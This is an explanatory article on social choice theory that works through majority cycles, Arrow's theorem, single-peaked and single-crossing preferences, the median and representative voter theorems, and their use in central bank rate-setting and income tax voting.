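# Single-peaked, single-crossing and value-restricted preferences: when majority rule avoids cycles

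## Majority cycles and restricted sets of rankings

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision, often by majority vote. Majority voting has a strong claim to be the right method for choosing between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to changes of mind in the right direction (a switch towards an option never harms it, and breaks a tie in its favour), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. With three or more options, a group can hold a majority vote on every pair, but the results may form a cycle in which every option loses to another. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785.

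Whether a majority cycle can occur depends on the voters' rankings. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be ordered from left to right so that, on each side of a voter's favourite, she likes options less the further they are from it. They are single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of options, preference switches at most once along the order. They are value-restricted if every three options include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that none ranks second, or one that none ranks third. With an odd number of voters, each of these conditions rules out majority cycles. Duncan Black described single-peaked preferences in 1948 and Kenneth Arrow arrived at them independently, as Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) note in their survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*.

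### Condorcet's three voters

Suppose three voters rank the options a, b and c. Voter 1 ranks them abc (a first, c last), voter 2 bca, and voter 3 cab. With three votes, each pair of options has a majority winner.

| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 | b wins 2–1 |
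| c against a | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 | c wins 2–1 |

A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, without ties unless the text mentions them. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings. Option a beats option b if more voters prefer a to b than b to a, and the majority relation records which option beats the other in each pair. A relation is transitive if, whenever a is above b and b is above c, a is also above c. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority relation in the table is not, since a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. This pattern is called a majority cycle. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option, and there is none in this example.

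A cycle is a practical problem because the order of voting decides the outcome. If a committee of these three votes first on a against b and then on the winner against c, it ends with c. If it starts with b against c, it ends with a, and if it starts with c against a, it ends with b. One reason Arrow later gave for wanting a transitive result is that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it.

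In Condorcet's own example, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, 23 of 60 voters rank the options abc, 17 bca, 2 bac, 10 cab and 8 cba. So b beats c by 42 to 18, c beats a by 35 to 25, and a beats b by 33 to 27. To resolve this cycle, Condorcet proposed accepting the results in order of the size of their majorities and stopping as soon as they settle the choice. Here the two largest, b over c and c over a, are enough to elect b, and the result for a over b is disregarded. His instructions for longer lists of options are vague, and scholars have struggled to work out what he meant. Domain restrictions instead leave pairwise majority voting unchanged and identify sets of rankings for which it avoids cycles.

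Without a limit on which rankings voters may hold, the majority relation can take any form. With three options, the three pairwise votes can come out in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Four options give 64 possible outcomes, only 24 of them rankings, and five options give 1,024, only 120 of them rankings. These counts do not show how often cycles occur, which depends on how often voters hold each ranking. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every one of these patterns arises from some profile, and Miller (2015) goes through the construction in *Complexities of Majority Voting*. For each pair in which x should beat y, the construction adds two voters. One ranks x first, y second and the remaining options below in some order. The other ranks the remaining options on top in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y, but they disagree about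 every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. This takes m(m − 1) voters, where m is the number of options, and every win has a margin of two votes. Adding one more voter, with any ranking, makes the total odd without changing any result.

### Having a winner and having a ranking

A group may want its pairwise votes to yield one option that beats the rest, or it may want a full ranking. A profile can provide the first without the second, though people often confuse the two. Miller has an example that amounts to inserting a fourth option, d, in second place in each of Condorcet's rankings, which gives adbc, bdca and cdab. Each voter prefers only one option to d, a different one for each voter, so d beats a, b and c by two votes to one. It is the Condorcet winner although nobody ranks it first. The voters' preferences among a, b and c have not changed, so those three still form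 a cycle below d. If d moves down to third place in each ranking (abdc, bcda, cadb), it loses to all the others. The cycle is then at the top, and there is no Condorcet winner.

A council that wants one bridge design can adopt d and ignore the cycle among a, b and c below it. But if d turns out to be too expensive, the council must choose among the other three, and none of them is a Condorcet winner. When there are no ties, a transitive majority relation prevents this, because the relation is transitive if and only if every subset of the options has a Condorcet winner. A transitive relation ranks the options, so the highest-ranked member of any subset beats the rest of that subset. If the relation is not transitive, there are options x, y and z such that x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. Since there are no ties, z beats x, and these three options have no Condorcet winner. Checking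 for cycles therefore requires looking at only three options at a time, however long the list.

### Odd and even numbers of voters

Theorems about majority cycles usually assume that the number of voters is odd, that everyone votes, and that no voter is indifferent between two options, so no pairwise vote can tie. Miller defends ruling out ties because they are very unlikely in a large election and small committees often have a way of breaking them, such as keeping the status quo or giving the chair a casting vote.

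Ties can make majority preference intransitive even when no three options beat one another in a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with two voters, whose rankings are cab and bca. They split on a against b and on b against c, but both rank c above a. If a tie means that the group regards two options as equally good, then transitivity requires a and c to be equally good, yet both voters prefer c.

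These two are Condorcet's voters 3 and 2. If a chair who ranks the options abc breaks their ties, the three rankings together are Condorcet's trio, and the majority cycles. A chair who ranks them cba instead produces the majority ranking c over b over a. A casting vote therefore removes ties but can create a cycle, so the chair's ranking has to fit the same structure as the voters' own. The economist Hervé Moulin used this idea in 1980 in the form of "phantom" voters, whose fixed rankings the rule counts alongside those of the real voters.

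Ties also complicate the definition of a winner. Elkind and colleagues call an option that loses to no other but may tie a weak Condorcet winner, while some writers simply call it a Condorcet winner. If voters may be indifferent, an odd number of voters no longer rules out ties, because a voter who is indifferent between two options is not counted for that pair. A theorem by Amartya Sen, which Mintz-Woo (2009) presents in slides on Sen's *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, therefore assumes instead that for every three options, the number of "concerned" voters, those not indifferent among all three, is odd.

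### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet found a flaw in one rule. In 1951 Arrow, an American economist, asked whether any rule could avoid such flaws. He considered rules that take a profile and return a ranking for the group, in which ties may appear, and his theorem concerns five conditions on them:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile, whatever rankings the voters hold.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
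- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose preferences the group's ranking follows in every profile, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how the voters rank x against y.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, and at least two voters, no rule meets all five.

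Independence, the least familiar of these, is easier to grasp through a rule that violates it, such as the Borda count. Under this rule, an option earns points for its place in each ranking. With three options, these can be two points for first place, one for second and none for third. In Condorcet's profile, all three options tie with three points each. If the voters then move only b, so that their rankings become bac, cab and bca, a has two points and c has three, so c ranks above a. The group's ranking of a and c has changed even though no voter's has, since voter 1 still prefers a to c and voters 2 and 3 still prefer c to a.

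Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but does not always produce a social ordering. With three voters and strict rankings of three options, only twelve of the 216 possible profiles contain a cycle. These are the six ways of distributing Condorcet's rankings among the voters and the six ways of distributing the reversed rankings cba, acb and bac. Majority voting still fails the social ordering condition, because unrestricted domain requires an ordering for every profile.

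Arrow defended unrestricted domain on the ground that a group looks for a rule before it knows what its members will prefer, so the rule must work for any preferences they might have. He accepted that this argument is weaker when the group knows something about those preferences beforehand. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for instance, the rule doesn't need to handle someone who wants a smaller slice. Without unrestricted domain, the rule must satisfy the other four conditions only on the profiles that can arise. Le Breton and Weymark's *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* surveys what happens to Arrow's conditions under restrictions that come from economic problems of this sort.

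A restriction on preferences can be realistic and still fail to prevent majority cycles. Suppose division a gives persons 1, 2 and 3 shares of two thirds, one third and nothing. Division b gives them one third, nothing and two thirds, and division c gives them nothing, two thirds and one third. If all three are selfish, they will rank the divisions abc, cab and bca respectively, which is Condorcet's profile again.

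Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter. Suppose that majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Some voter belongs to both of the first two majorities, and she must rank the options abc. By the same reasoning, some voter ranks them bca and another ranks them cab. This cycle therefore requires all three of Condorcet's rankings to be present in the electorate, and the opposite cycle requires all three of their reversals. A restriction that excludes at least one ranking from each of these two sets prevents both cycles.

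### Limits on each voter and properties of a profile

Suppose everyone on a committee regards b as a compromise and nobody ranks it last among the three options. Each member then has four possible rankings: abc, bac, bca and cba. This excludes cab from Condorcet's trio and acb from the reversed trio, so an odd number of members cannot produce a cycle. This is the smallest case of single-peakedness, with b in the middle. The restriction is set before anybody votes and applies to each voter separately, so any combination of permitted rankings is a permitted profile.

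Other restrictions concern only how the voters' rankings relate to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of three voters, at least two of whom always hold the same ranking. That shared ranking is then the majority relation, so there can be no cycle, yet each voter may still hold any ranking. A similar restriction requires that there be some option that no committee member ranks last, without specifying in advance which one. Voters 1 and 2 in Condorcet's example meet this condition because neither ranks b last. Voters 2 and 3 meet it with c, and voters 3 and 1 meet it with a. All three together do not meet it, but inspecting each ranking separately would not reveal this.

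Writers on social choice have mostly used "domain" for a set of rankings that each voter may hold. Elkind and colleagues define a domain restriction more broadly, as a set of profiles, which covers both fixed sets of rankings and conditions on a profile as a whole. A group with good reason to think that its members' rankings all come from a suitable fixed set can adopt pairwise majority voting and expect no cycles. But if a researcher finds after an election that the ballots fit some left-to-right order, this explains only why that election had no cycle, because the next set of ballots may fit a different order or none.

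A single-peaked or single-crossing profile stays so when voters or options drop out, but a profile that merely has a winner can lose it. Elkind and colleagues show this with four voters who rank three options abc, abc, bca and cab. Option a beats b by three to one and ties with c, so it is a weak Condorcet winner. If one of the two abc voters drops out, the remaining three produce a majority cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

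## Setting an interest rate: Black's median voter theorem

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has a committee of twelve voting members who must choose a single target range for its main interest rate, a quarter of a percentage point wide. On 29 October 2025 they cut the rate by a quarter point, to 3.75–4%. The Federal Reserve (2025) recorded ten votes in favour and two against, with Stephen Miran preferring a half-point cut and Jeffrey Schmid preferring no change. On 10 December the committee cut the rate by another quarter point, by nine votes to three. Miran again preferred a half-point cut, and Austan Goolsbee joined Schmid in preferring no change, as the Federal Reserve announced that day.

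Both times the winning option lay between those that the dissenters preferred. If the twelve members who voted in December are ordered by the cut each supported, Miran is at one end, Goolsbee and Schmid are at the other, and the two people in the middle both supported a quarter point. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, the favourite of the middle voter in such an order beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Economists call this result the median voter theorem.

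### Single-peaked rankings

An axis is a left-to-right order of the options, and for interest rates the obvious axis is numerical order. A single-peaked ranking, as before, falls away on both sides of the voter's favourite (her peak), and in a single-peaked profile one axis works for all the voters. There are two other ways to state the condition on a ranking, both useful in proofs:

- No valley: whenever y lies between x and z on the axis, the voter does not rank y last of the three.
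- No gaps: for every number k, the voter's k best options are neighbours on the axis, with no other option in between.

To see that these are equivalent, suppose first that a voter's ranking falls away from its peak, and let y lie between x and z. Either y is the peak, or it lies between the peak and one of the other two, so she prefers y to at least one of them and there is no valley. Without valleys there can be no gaps, because an option missing from the middle of her k best would rank below options on both sides of it. Finally, suppose there are no gaps and x lies between the peak and y. The options she ranks at or above y include the peak and y, so they also include x, which means she prefers x to y.

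Single-peakedness does not restrict how a member ranks options on opposite sides of her peak. A member whose favourite is 3.5% may prefer 4% to 3.25%, even though 3.25% is nearer, because she worries more about inflation than about unemployment.

The no-gaps version makes single-peaked rankings easy to count. The last-place option must be at one end of the axis, because the others must form an unbroken stretch. The second-to-last option must be at one end of what remains, and so on until one option is left. That makes m − 1 choices between two ends, so an axis with m options has 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings. This is 8 of the 24 possible rankings for four options and 512 of 3,628,800 for ten.

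### Why the median wins

Suppose five members choose among five rates, and rank them as follows.

| Member | Rates in per cent, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3.25, 3.5, 3.75, 4 |
| 2 | 3.25, 3.5, 3, 3.75, 4 |
| 3 | 3.5, 3.75, 4, 3.25, 3 |
| 4 | 3.75, 3.5, 4, 3.25, 3 |
| 5 | 4, 3.75, 3.5, 3.25, 3 |

Counting first choices gives a five-way tie. In pairwise votes, however, 3.5% beats 3.25% and 3.75% by three to two, and beats 3% and 4% by four to one.

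To prove the theorem in general, let the number of voters, n, be odd, and let p be the median peak, the middle one when the voters' favourites are ordered along the axis. Take any rival x to the right of p. At least (n + 1)/2 voters have their favourite at p or to the left of it. For each of them, p is either her favourite or lies between her favourite and x, so she prefers p to x. These voters are a majority, so p beats x. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that p beats any rival to its left. If n is even, as at the Federal Reserve, there are two middle peaks. Each of them, and any option between them, gets at least half the votes against every rival, so it can tie but cannot lose.

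The rest of the majority relation is also transitive when n is odd. If we remove the winner p, the remaining options still lie on a line and every voter's ranking of them is still single-peaked, so the median of the voters' new favourites beats every other remaining option. Repeating this produces a ranking in which each option beats all those after it. In the example, removing 3.5% leaves the favourites 3%, 3.25%, 3.75%, 3.75% and 4%, so 3.75% comes second, followed by 4%, 3.25% and 3%.

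This happens to be member 3's own ranking, but the middle voter does not always agree with the majority all the way down. Suppose three voters rank four options abcd, bcda and cbad, which are all single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d. The median peak is b. The majority puts b first, then c, and then a above d by two votes to one, so the majority ranking is bcad. No voter holds it. The middle voter ranks d above a, and single-peakedness ties only the group's first choice to hers. (Single-crossing preferences do provide a representative voter, whose whole ranking is the majority's.)

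The majority ranking is itself single-peaked, even if no voter holds it. If y lay between x and z on the axis and the majority ranking placed it below both, one majority would prefer x to y and another would prefer z to y. Some voter would belong to both majorities and so rank y below both x and z, which single-peaked preferences rule out.

### Misreporting and phantom votes

A committee could also take the average of its members' favourite rates, but the result would then depend on who exaggerates last and most. In the example, the average and the median are both 3.5%. Suppose member 5, who wants 4%, claims to want 6.5%. The average rises to 4%. Member 1, who wants 3%, can then bring it down to 3% by asking for minus 2%.

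Under the median rule, member 5 gains nothing by asking for 6.5%, because the middle favourite is still 3.5%. She can change the result only by claiming to want less than 3.5%, which would move it further from what she wants. The same is true of everyone else above the median. Members below it can only push the result up, and a member at the median already has her favourite. The median rule is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences. Without a restriction on preferences, voters can manipulate every non-trivial voting rule with three or more options, by a theorem of Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) that Elkind and colleagues cite.

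In 1980, Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules share this advantage. He considered rules that ask each voter only for her favourite point on a line. He required a rule to treat all voters alike, to be strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, and never to pick a point if another would suit one voter better and nobody worse. The rules that meet these conditions are exactly those that pick the median of the n voters' favourites and n − 1 fixed points, the phantom votes mentioned earlier, which can be placed anywhere on the line. Because the phantoms do not depend on the reports, a voter can still only push the median away from her true favourite by misreporting it.

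With five members there are four phantoms. If two are at each extreme of the line, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If all four are at the bottom, the rule picks the lowest favourite. Moulin's family also includes rules that require a broad consensus for change. With one phantom at each extreme and two at the current interest rate, the committee moves the rate only if at least four of the five members want to move it in the same direction. Suppose the members' favourites are 3%, 3.25%, 3.5%, 3.75% and 4%. A current rate of 3.75% then stays unchanged, although three members want it lower. A current rate of 4.5% falls to 3.75%, and one of 2.5% rises to 3.25%.

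### Central bank committees and their chairs

Most committees never vote on the median option against each of its rivals, but the Bank of England's nine-member committee came unusually close in August 2025. The chair, Andrew Bailey, first asked for a vote on cutting the rate from 4.25% to 4%. Four members were in favour, four wanted to stay at 4.25%, and Alan Taylor wanted 3.75%, so no option had a majority. Bailey then put 4% directly against 4.25%. Taylor switched to 4%, which won by five votes to four, according to the minutes in the Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary, August 2025* (2025). Business Day's *Bank of England cuts rate to 4% in 5-4 vote* (2025) reported that the committee had never needed a second vote before.

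The median (fifth) of the nine rates that members first supported was 4%, and that rate won. The committee did not vote on 4% against 3.75%, but 4% would have won eight to one if all nine members had single-peaked preferences.

The Federal Reserve's votes cannot test the theorem. The record gives each dissenter's preferred rate, but for the other members it shows only that they voted for the proposal. Some of the nine who backed the December cut may have preferred a different option. Treating their votes as first choices would always put the median at the winning option, because a proposal needs the support of more than half the committee to pass.

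There is also reason to doubt that members vote for their favourite rates. In *Committee decision-making at Sweden's Riksbank*, Chappell and McGregor (2018) used records of individual members' preferences to estimate that members gave little weight to their own preferences when voting and tended to defer to what they saw as the committee's consensus. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, recalled that there were in effect only two "dissent seats" at any meeting.

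The median option also has to be proposed before it can win. Suppose the current rate is 3%, the median member wants 3.5%, and the chair wants 4%. If only the chair may make a proposal, and rejecting it means staying at 3%, she can propose just under 4%. A median member who dislikes errors equally in both directions will accept, and so will everyone who wants a higher rate than the median member. The result is almost half a percentage point above the median member's preferred rate, even though all preferences are single-peaked. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of agenda power in 1978.

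Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary policy by committee*, compared four models of how a committee sets the interest rate. In the first, a simple majority adopts the median member's preferred rate. In the second, the chair controls the agenda, and in the third, the chair dictates the rate. In the fourth, the consensus model, any change needs more than a simple majority. They fitted each model to the interest rate decisions of the central banks of Canada, England, Sweden, the euro area and the United States. The consensus model fitted best for all five banks, although the banks' formal procedures differ.

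Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's consensus model assumes that a change needs more than a simple majority. In *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (2020), they derived a similar outcome from bargaining. The chair proposes a rate, and any change needs both the chair's approval and a majority. If the proposal fails, the median member may get to make a counter-proposal, which is more likely the more inclusive the chair is. When this probability is moderate, the committee keeps the current rate if it lies between the rates the chair and the median member prefer. Otherwise, it moves the rate to the nearer of the two. If the median member prefers 3.5% and the chair prefers 4%, a current rate of 3% rises to 3.5%, one of 4.5% falls to 4%, and one of 3.75% stays the same. Black's theorem gives 3.5% in all three cases.

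The data covered 274 regular meetings of the Federal Reserve's committee between October 1974 and December 2008, excluding 1979–82, when the committee was not targeting the interest rate directly. It left the rate unchanged at about 53% of these meetings. A dictator whose preferred rate shifted with every new figure for inflation or unemployment would change the rate each time, so Riboni and Ruge-Murcia let their dictator ignore differences of up to a quarter point between the preferred and current rates. The model with a moderately inclusive chair still fitted the data better, for the whole period and for each of the five chairs.

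This result also counts against the simplest median model, since two people's preferences explain the decisions better than one person's. A series of interest rates does not reveal whose favourite the committee is following, so a committee that always followed its median member, and ignored gaps of the same size, would look the same in the data as the dictator. Nor can the data show whether the chair wanted higher or lower rates than the median member. Black's theorem therefore seems to be a poor guide to the exact rate set at a given meeting, but the median member still limits what a chair can get through. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia conclude that no chair can stray far from the median view.

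### Why rates invite single peaks, and what can spoil them

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia did not test whether preferences were single-peaked, because their model implies it. In the model, a higher interest rate means lower inflation later on. All members have the same inflation target, but each has her own weight λ, between 0 and 1. She loses λ for every point by which inflation exceeds the target and 1 − λ for every point by which it falls short. Shocks make inflation uncertain, so a member with a high λ plays safe and wants a higher interest rate. Her favourite rate is

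a + bπ + dy + ε,

where π is current inflation, y is output, ε is a shock common to everyone, and only the constant a differs between members. As the rate moves away from this point, in either direction, expected inflation moves further from what she is aiming for, so her preferences have a single peak. The same reasoning applies to many numerical choices, such as a budget or a speed limit, where too much and too little are both bad and a bigger error is worse.

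Single-peakedness fails when a member thinks a half measure is worse than either extreme. She might believe that a half-point cut would revive the economy, while a quarter-point cut would only signal alarm. She then ranks the half point first, no change second and the quarter point last, so her preferences have a valley in the middle. Suppose a second member ranks no change first, then the quarter point, then the half point, and a third ranks the quarter point first, then the half point, then no change. Their rankings have the same pattern as those of Condorcet's voters, and the majority cycles. Reordering the axis does not help, because the middle option can't be anyone's last choice under single-peaked preferences, and here each option is last for somebody. A valley does not always cause a cycle, and value restriction allows some valleys.

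The choice may also involve more than the rate. On 29 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's committee kept its rate at 3.5–3.75% by eight votes to four, with more dissents than at any meeting in 34 years, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) recorded that Miran wanted a quarter-point cut. The other three dissenters, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, agreed with the rate but objected to an "easing bias" in the statement, a hint that further cuts might come. Hammack cited economic uncertainty as a reason not to lean towards cuts (*Statement from Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland President Beth Hammack*, 2026).

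These votes still fit on one axis, which runs from a cut, through no change with the hint and then no change without it, to a rise. In July the same three members voted for a quarter-point rise (Federal Reserve, 2026), which supports this reading. But other combinations of rate and wording have no obvious place on the axis. A cut now with a promise of no more means a lower rate today than no change with a strong hint of several cuts, but perhaps a higher rate next year. Members who care mostly about today's rate and members who care mostly about next year's will rank these two packages in opposite orders. If the members share no axis, Black's theorem no longer applies, even though each may have a clear idea of the best rate.

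## Voting on an income tax: single-crossing preferences

It may be possible to put voters in order even when they share no axis for arranging the options. The standard example is income tax, where voters can be ordered by income because poorer voters generally gain more from redistribution than richer ones.

Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150 thousand dollars a year, so that the mean income Y is 60 and the median is 40. They vote on a flat tax at rate t and share the revenue equally. Taxation also wastes some money, and the waste grows with the square of the rate, so a person who earns y ends up with

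(1 − t)y + (t − t²/2)Y.

At a rate of one third, the tax raises 20 per person, of which 3.3 is wasted and each person gets 16.7 back. If the rate rises slightly, a person with income y pays y times the increase in extra tax and gets back about (1 − t)Y times the increase, where Y is mean income. Her best rate makes these amounts equal, so it is t = 1 − y/Y, or zero if she earns more than the mean. For the median earner, it is one third.

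| Income | Best rate | Left with no tax | Left at 1/3 | Left at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2/3 | 20 | 30 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 30 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 1/3 | 40 | 43.3 | 42.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 56.7 | 52.5 |
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 116.7 | 97.5 |

A person's gain from replacing a rate t with a higher rate t′ is

(t′ − t)[(1 − (t + t′)/2)Y − y].

For any two rates, the gain from the higher one falls linearly as income y rises and is zero at exactly one income, (1 − (t + t′)/2)Y. Everyone who earns less than that prefers the higher rate, and everyone who earns more prefers the lower one. In a vote between rates of one third and one half, the dividing income is 35, and one third wins by three votes to two with the support of the three highest earners. In a vote between zero and one third, the dividing income is 50, and one third again wins by three to two, this time with the support of the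 three lowest earners.

### Lining up the voters

The five earners have single-crossing preferences when lined up by income, because each pair of rates splits the line at no more than one point. That point may differ from pair to pair, but the voters must stay in the same order. Paul Rothstein, who studied this condition in 1990 and 1991, called it order restriction.

Some economists reserve the term "single-crossing" for a version that also orders the options and requires every switch along the line of voters to go from an earlier option to a later one. This version is no more restrictive if we can choose the order of the options, because we can list them from best to worst in the leftmost voter's ranking. She then prefers the earlier option in every pair, so any switch further along the line must be towards the later one.

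The tax preferences in the table are both single-peaked and single-crossing, but single-crossing does not depend on single-peakedness. If the benefit were any function B(t) of the rate, a voter with income y would gain B(t′) − B(t) − (t′ − t)y from raising the rate from t to t′, which is still linear in income. Suppose, for example, that running an income tax at any rate above zero costs an extra 3 per person, and the options are zero, 20% and 40%.

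| Income | Left at 0% | Left at 20% | Left at 40% | Ranking of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 23.8 | 28.2 | 40, 20, 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 31.8 | 34.2 | 40, 20, 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 40, 0, 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 55.8 | 52.2 | 0, 20, 40 |
| 150 | 150 | 127.8 | 106.2 | 0, 20, 40 |

The median earner now likes 20% least, because at that rate her net gain from redistribution does not cover her share of the running costs. Each of the three rates is somebody's last choice, so the profile is not single-peaked on any axis. It is still single-crossing, and the majority ranks 40% first, zero second and 20% last.

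The 20% rate is nobody's favourite. Some option had to be, because a single-crossing profile in which every option is somebody's favourite must also be single-peaked, as Elkind and colleagues note. Suppose that, in the order just described, some voter ranks y below both an earlier option x and a later option z. Everyone to her left prefers x to y, and everyone to her right prefers z to y, so y is nobody's favourite.

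### The representative voter

In both tables, the majority ranking is the same as the median earner's. Rothstein proved in 1991 that this always happens when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-crossing, a result known as the representative voter theorem.

To prove this, suppose there are 2k − 1 voters in line and the middle one, voter k, prefers a to b. The voters who prefer b cannot be on both sides of her, since preference would then switch twice. So everyone on at least one side agrees with her. She and the voters on that side number k, which is a majority. This holds for every pair of options, so the majority relation is the same as her ranking and is therefore transitive. With an even number of voters, one option beats another when both middle voters prefer it, and the vote is a tie when they disagree.

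Black's theorem does not guarantee that any voter holds the majority ranking. None of the three single-peaked voters in the previous section (abcd, bcda and cbad) did, so by Rothstein's theorem their preferences cannot be single-crossing. We can also check this directly. Only the first voter prefers a to b, only the second prefers d to a, and only the third prefers c to b. Single-crossing would require each of them to stand at an end of the line, which is impossible for three voters.

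The difference matters when some options are unavailable. If these three voters can choose only between a and d, the voter whose favourite won the full contest is outvoted. Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, point out that under single-crossing preferences the same voter is decisive whatever the agenda, so whoever chooses the tax rates on the ballot can change the result but not which voter's ranking decides it.

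However, naming one's favourite is less safe than under single-peaked preferences. Suppose the two poorest voters in the second table name 20%, for whatever reason, and the two richest name zero. If the median earner names her favourite, 40%, the middle report is 20%, which is her worst outcome. She does better by naming zero, which makes the middle report zero. Saporiti and Tohmé propose that voters first elect one of themselves as a representative by pairwise majority, and then let the representative choose the policy. Only options that are somebody's favourite then remain in contention, and by the argument above, preferences over those are single-peaked.

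With more than three options, single-crossing also allows fewer different rankings than single-peakedness does. As we move along the line of voters, the ranking changes only when at least one pair of options switches order, and no pair can switch twice. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a profile can contain at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. For three options the maximum is four, the same as for single-peaked preferences. For ten it is 46, compared with 512 for single-peaked preferences. In a large electorate, one or two people with unusual views can break the restriction, although the majority relation may still be transitive.

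### From optimal taxes to the size of government

The single-crossing condition came into economics through the British economist James Mirrlees's 1971 theory of the best income tax, which did not involve voting. Mirrlees assumed that more productive workers need less extra consumption to persuade them to earn another dollar. On a graph of earnings against consumption, each worker has curves that join the combinations she likes equally well. Under Mirrlees's assumption, a curve of one worker crosses a curve of another at most once.

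In 1977, Kevin Roberts showed that if the order of people by income is the same under every tax policy, then richer people want lower rates and the median earner is decisive. People may work less when taxes rise, as long as this order doesn't change. The condition would fail if a doctor went part-time at high tax rates and ended up earning less than a nurse.

Roberts's result was useful because preferences over tax rates can fail to be single-peaked when people adjust how much they work. An extra percentage point of tax costs a person one per cent of what she currently earns. If she works less as taxes rise, each further point costs her less than the one before, and once she stops working it costs her nothing. She may therefore like no tax best but prefer a high rate to a middle one. At the middle rate she has already stopped working and lives on the benefit, so she wants the benefit to be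 as large as possible. Thomas Romer had studied this difficulty in 1975.

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) uses Roberts's result in a theory of why governments grow. In the model, people differ only in productivity and choose how much to work, and a flat tax pays for an equal benefit to everyone. If people consume more when they become better off, then more productive people earn more at every tax rate, which gives the fixed order of incomes that Roberts's result requires. Meltzer and Richard note that the argument does not need single-peaked preferences.

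Let m be mean income divided by the decisive voter's income. Let a be the percentage change in mean income when the benefit rises by 1%, and b the percentage change when the share of earnings that people keep rises by 1%. The decisive voter's best rate is then

t = (m − 1 + a) / (m − 1 + a + mb).

If a is zero and b is 0.5, a ratio of 1.5 gives a tax rate of 40% and a ratio of 2 gives 50%. Stronger effects on work (a larger b, or a negative a) lower the rate, which is why the poorer half does not vote to equalise incomes fully.

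In this theory, government may grow because incomes at the top pull the mean further above the median, or because poorer people gain the vote. If only the three richest people in the first table could vote, the decisive voter would earn 60, exactly the mean, and there would be no tax. When all five can vote, the tax rate is one third.

By the 1990s economists had several such conditions under different names. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that they all imply, or are equivalent to, one general condition that depends only on how voters rank the options.

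### Does more inequality bring more redistribution?

The prediction is about mean income relative to median income, not inequality in general. If the person on 20 lost half her income to the person on 150, inequality would rise, but the mean and median would stay the same, and the median earner would still want a rate of one third. If the top income instead rose from 150 to 250, the mean would rise to 80 and the median earner would want a rate of one half. Many tests use the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across the whole population on a scale from 0 to 1 and would rise in both cases.

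The cleanest evidence that the median voter is decisive comes from a laboratory experiment. Agranov and Palfrey (2015), in *Equilibrium tax rates and income redistribution*, put 228 participants into small economies with five workers each. Four workers had wages of 2, 6, 10 and 14, and the fifth had 18 in some groups and 35 in others. Each group set a tax rate, either by taking the median of its members' proposals or by electing one of two candidates, and the members then decided how much to work. The model predicted a rate of 28% in the more equal groups and 53% in the less equal ones, and the average rates were 26% and 50%. Preferences in this design should also be single-peaked, so the experiment does not test whether single-crossing alone is enough to make the median voter decisive.

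Evidence from actual governments is weaker. Agranov and Palfrey review the older studies. Meltzer and Richard found in 1983 that US spending on redistribution between 1936 and 1977 rose with the ratio of mean to median income. Branko Milanovic found in 2000 that, among 24 democracies, the more unequal ones redistributed more to the poor, but he found little sign that the median voter was the reason. Roberto Perotti's 1996 study of 67 countries found no significant link between inequality and tax rates on the middle class. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* used data on the US states from 1979 to 1991 and found little support for the theory. Kenworthy and McCall (2008) also found little support in *Inequality, Public Opinion, and Redistribution*, which followed eight countries through the 1980s and 1990s.

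Recent work is also divided. In *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang (2024) estimated how far US taxes and transfers offset a shift in market income from one fifth of the population to another. The offset was largest for the middle fifth, as one would expect if politicians court the median voter. But Parsons and Naghshpour (2025) examined 126 countries between 1988 and 2021 and found that, outside the OECD group of mostly rich countries, more democratic governments redistributed less. This counts against the argument that extending the vote increases redistribution.

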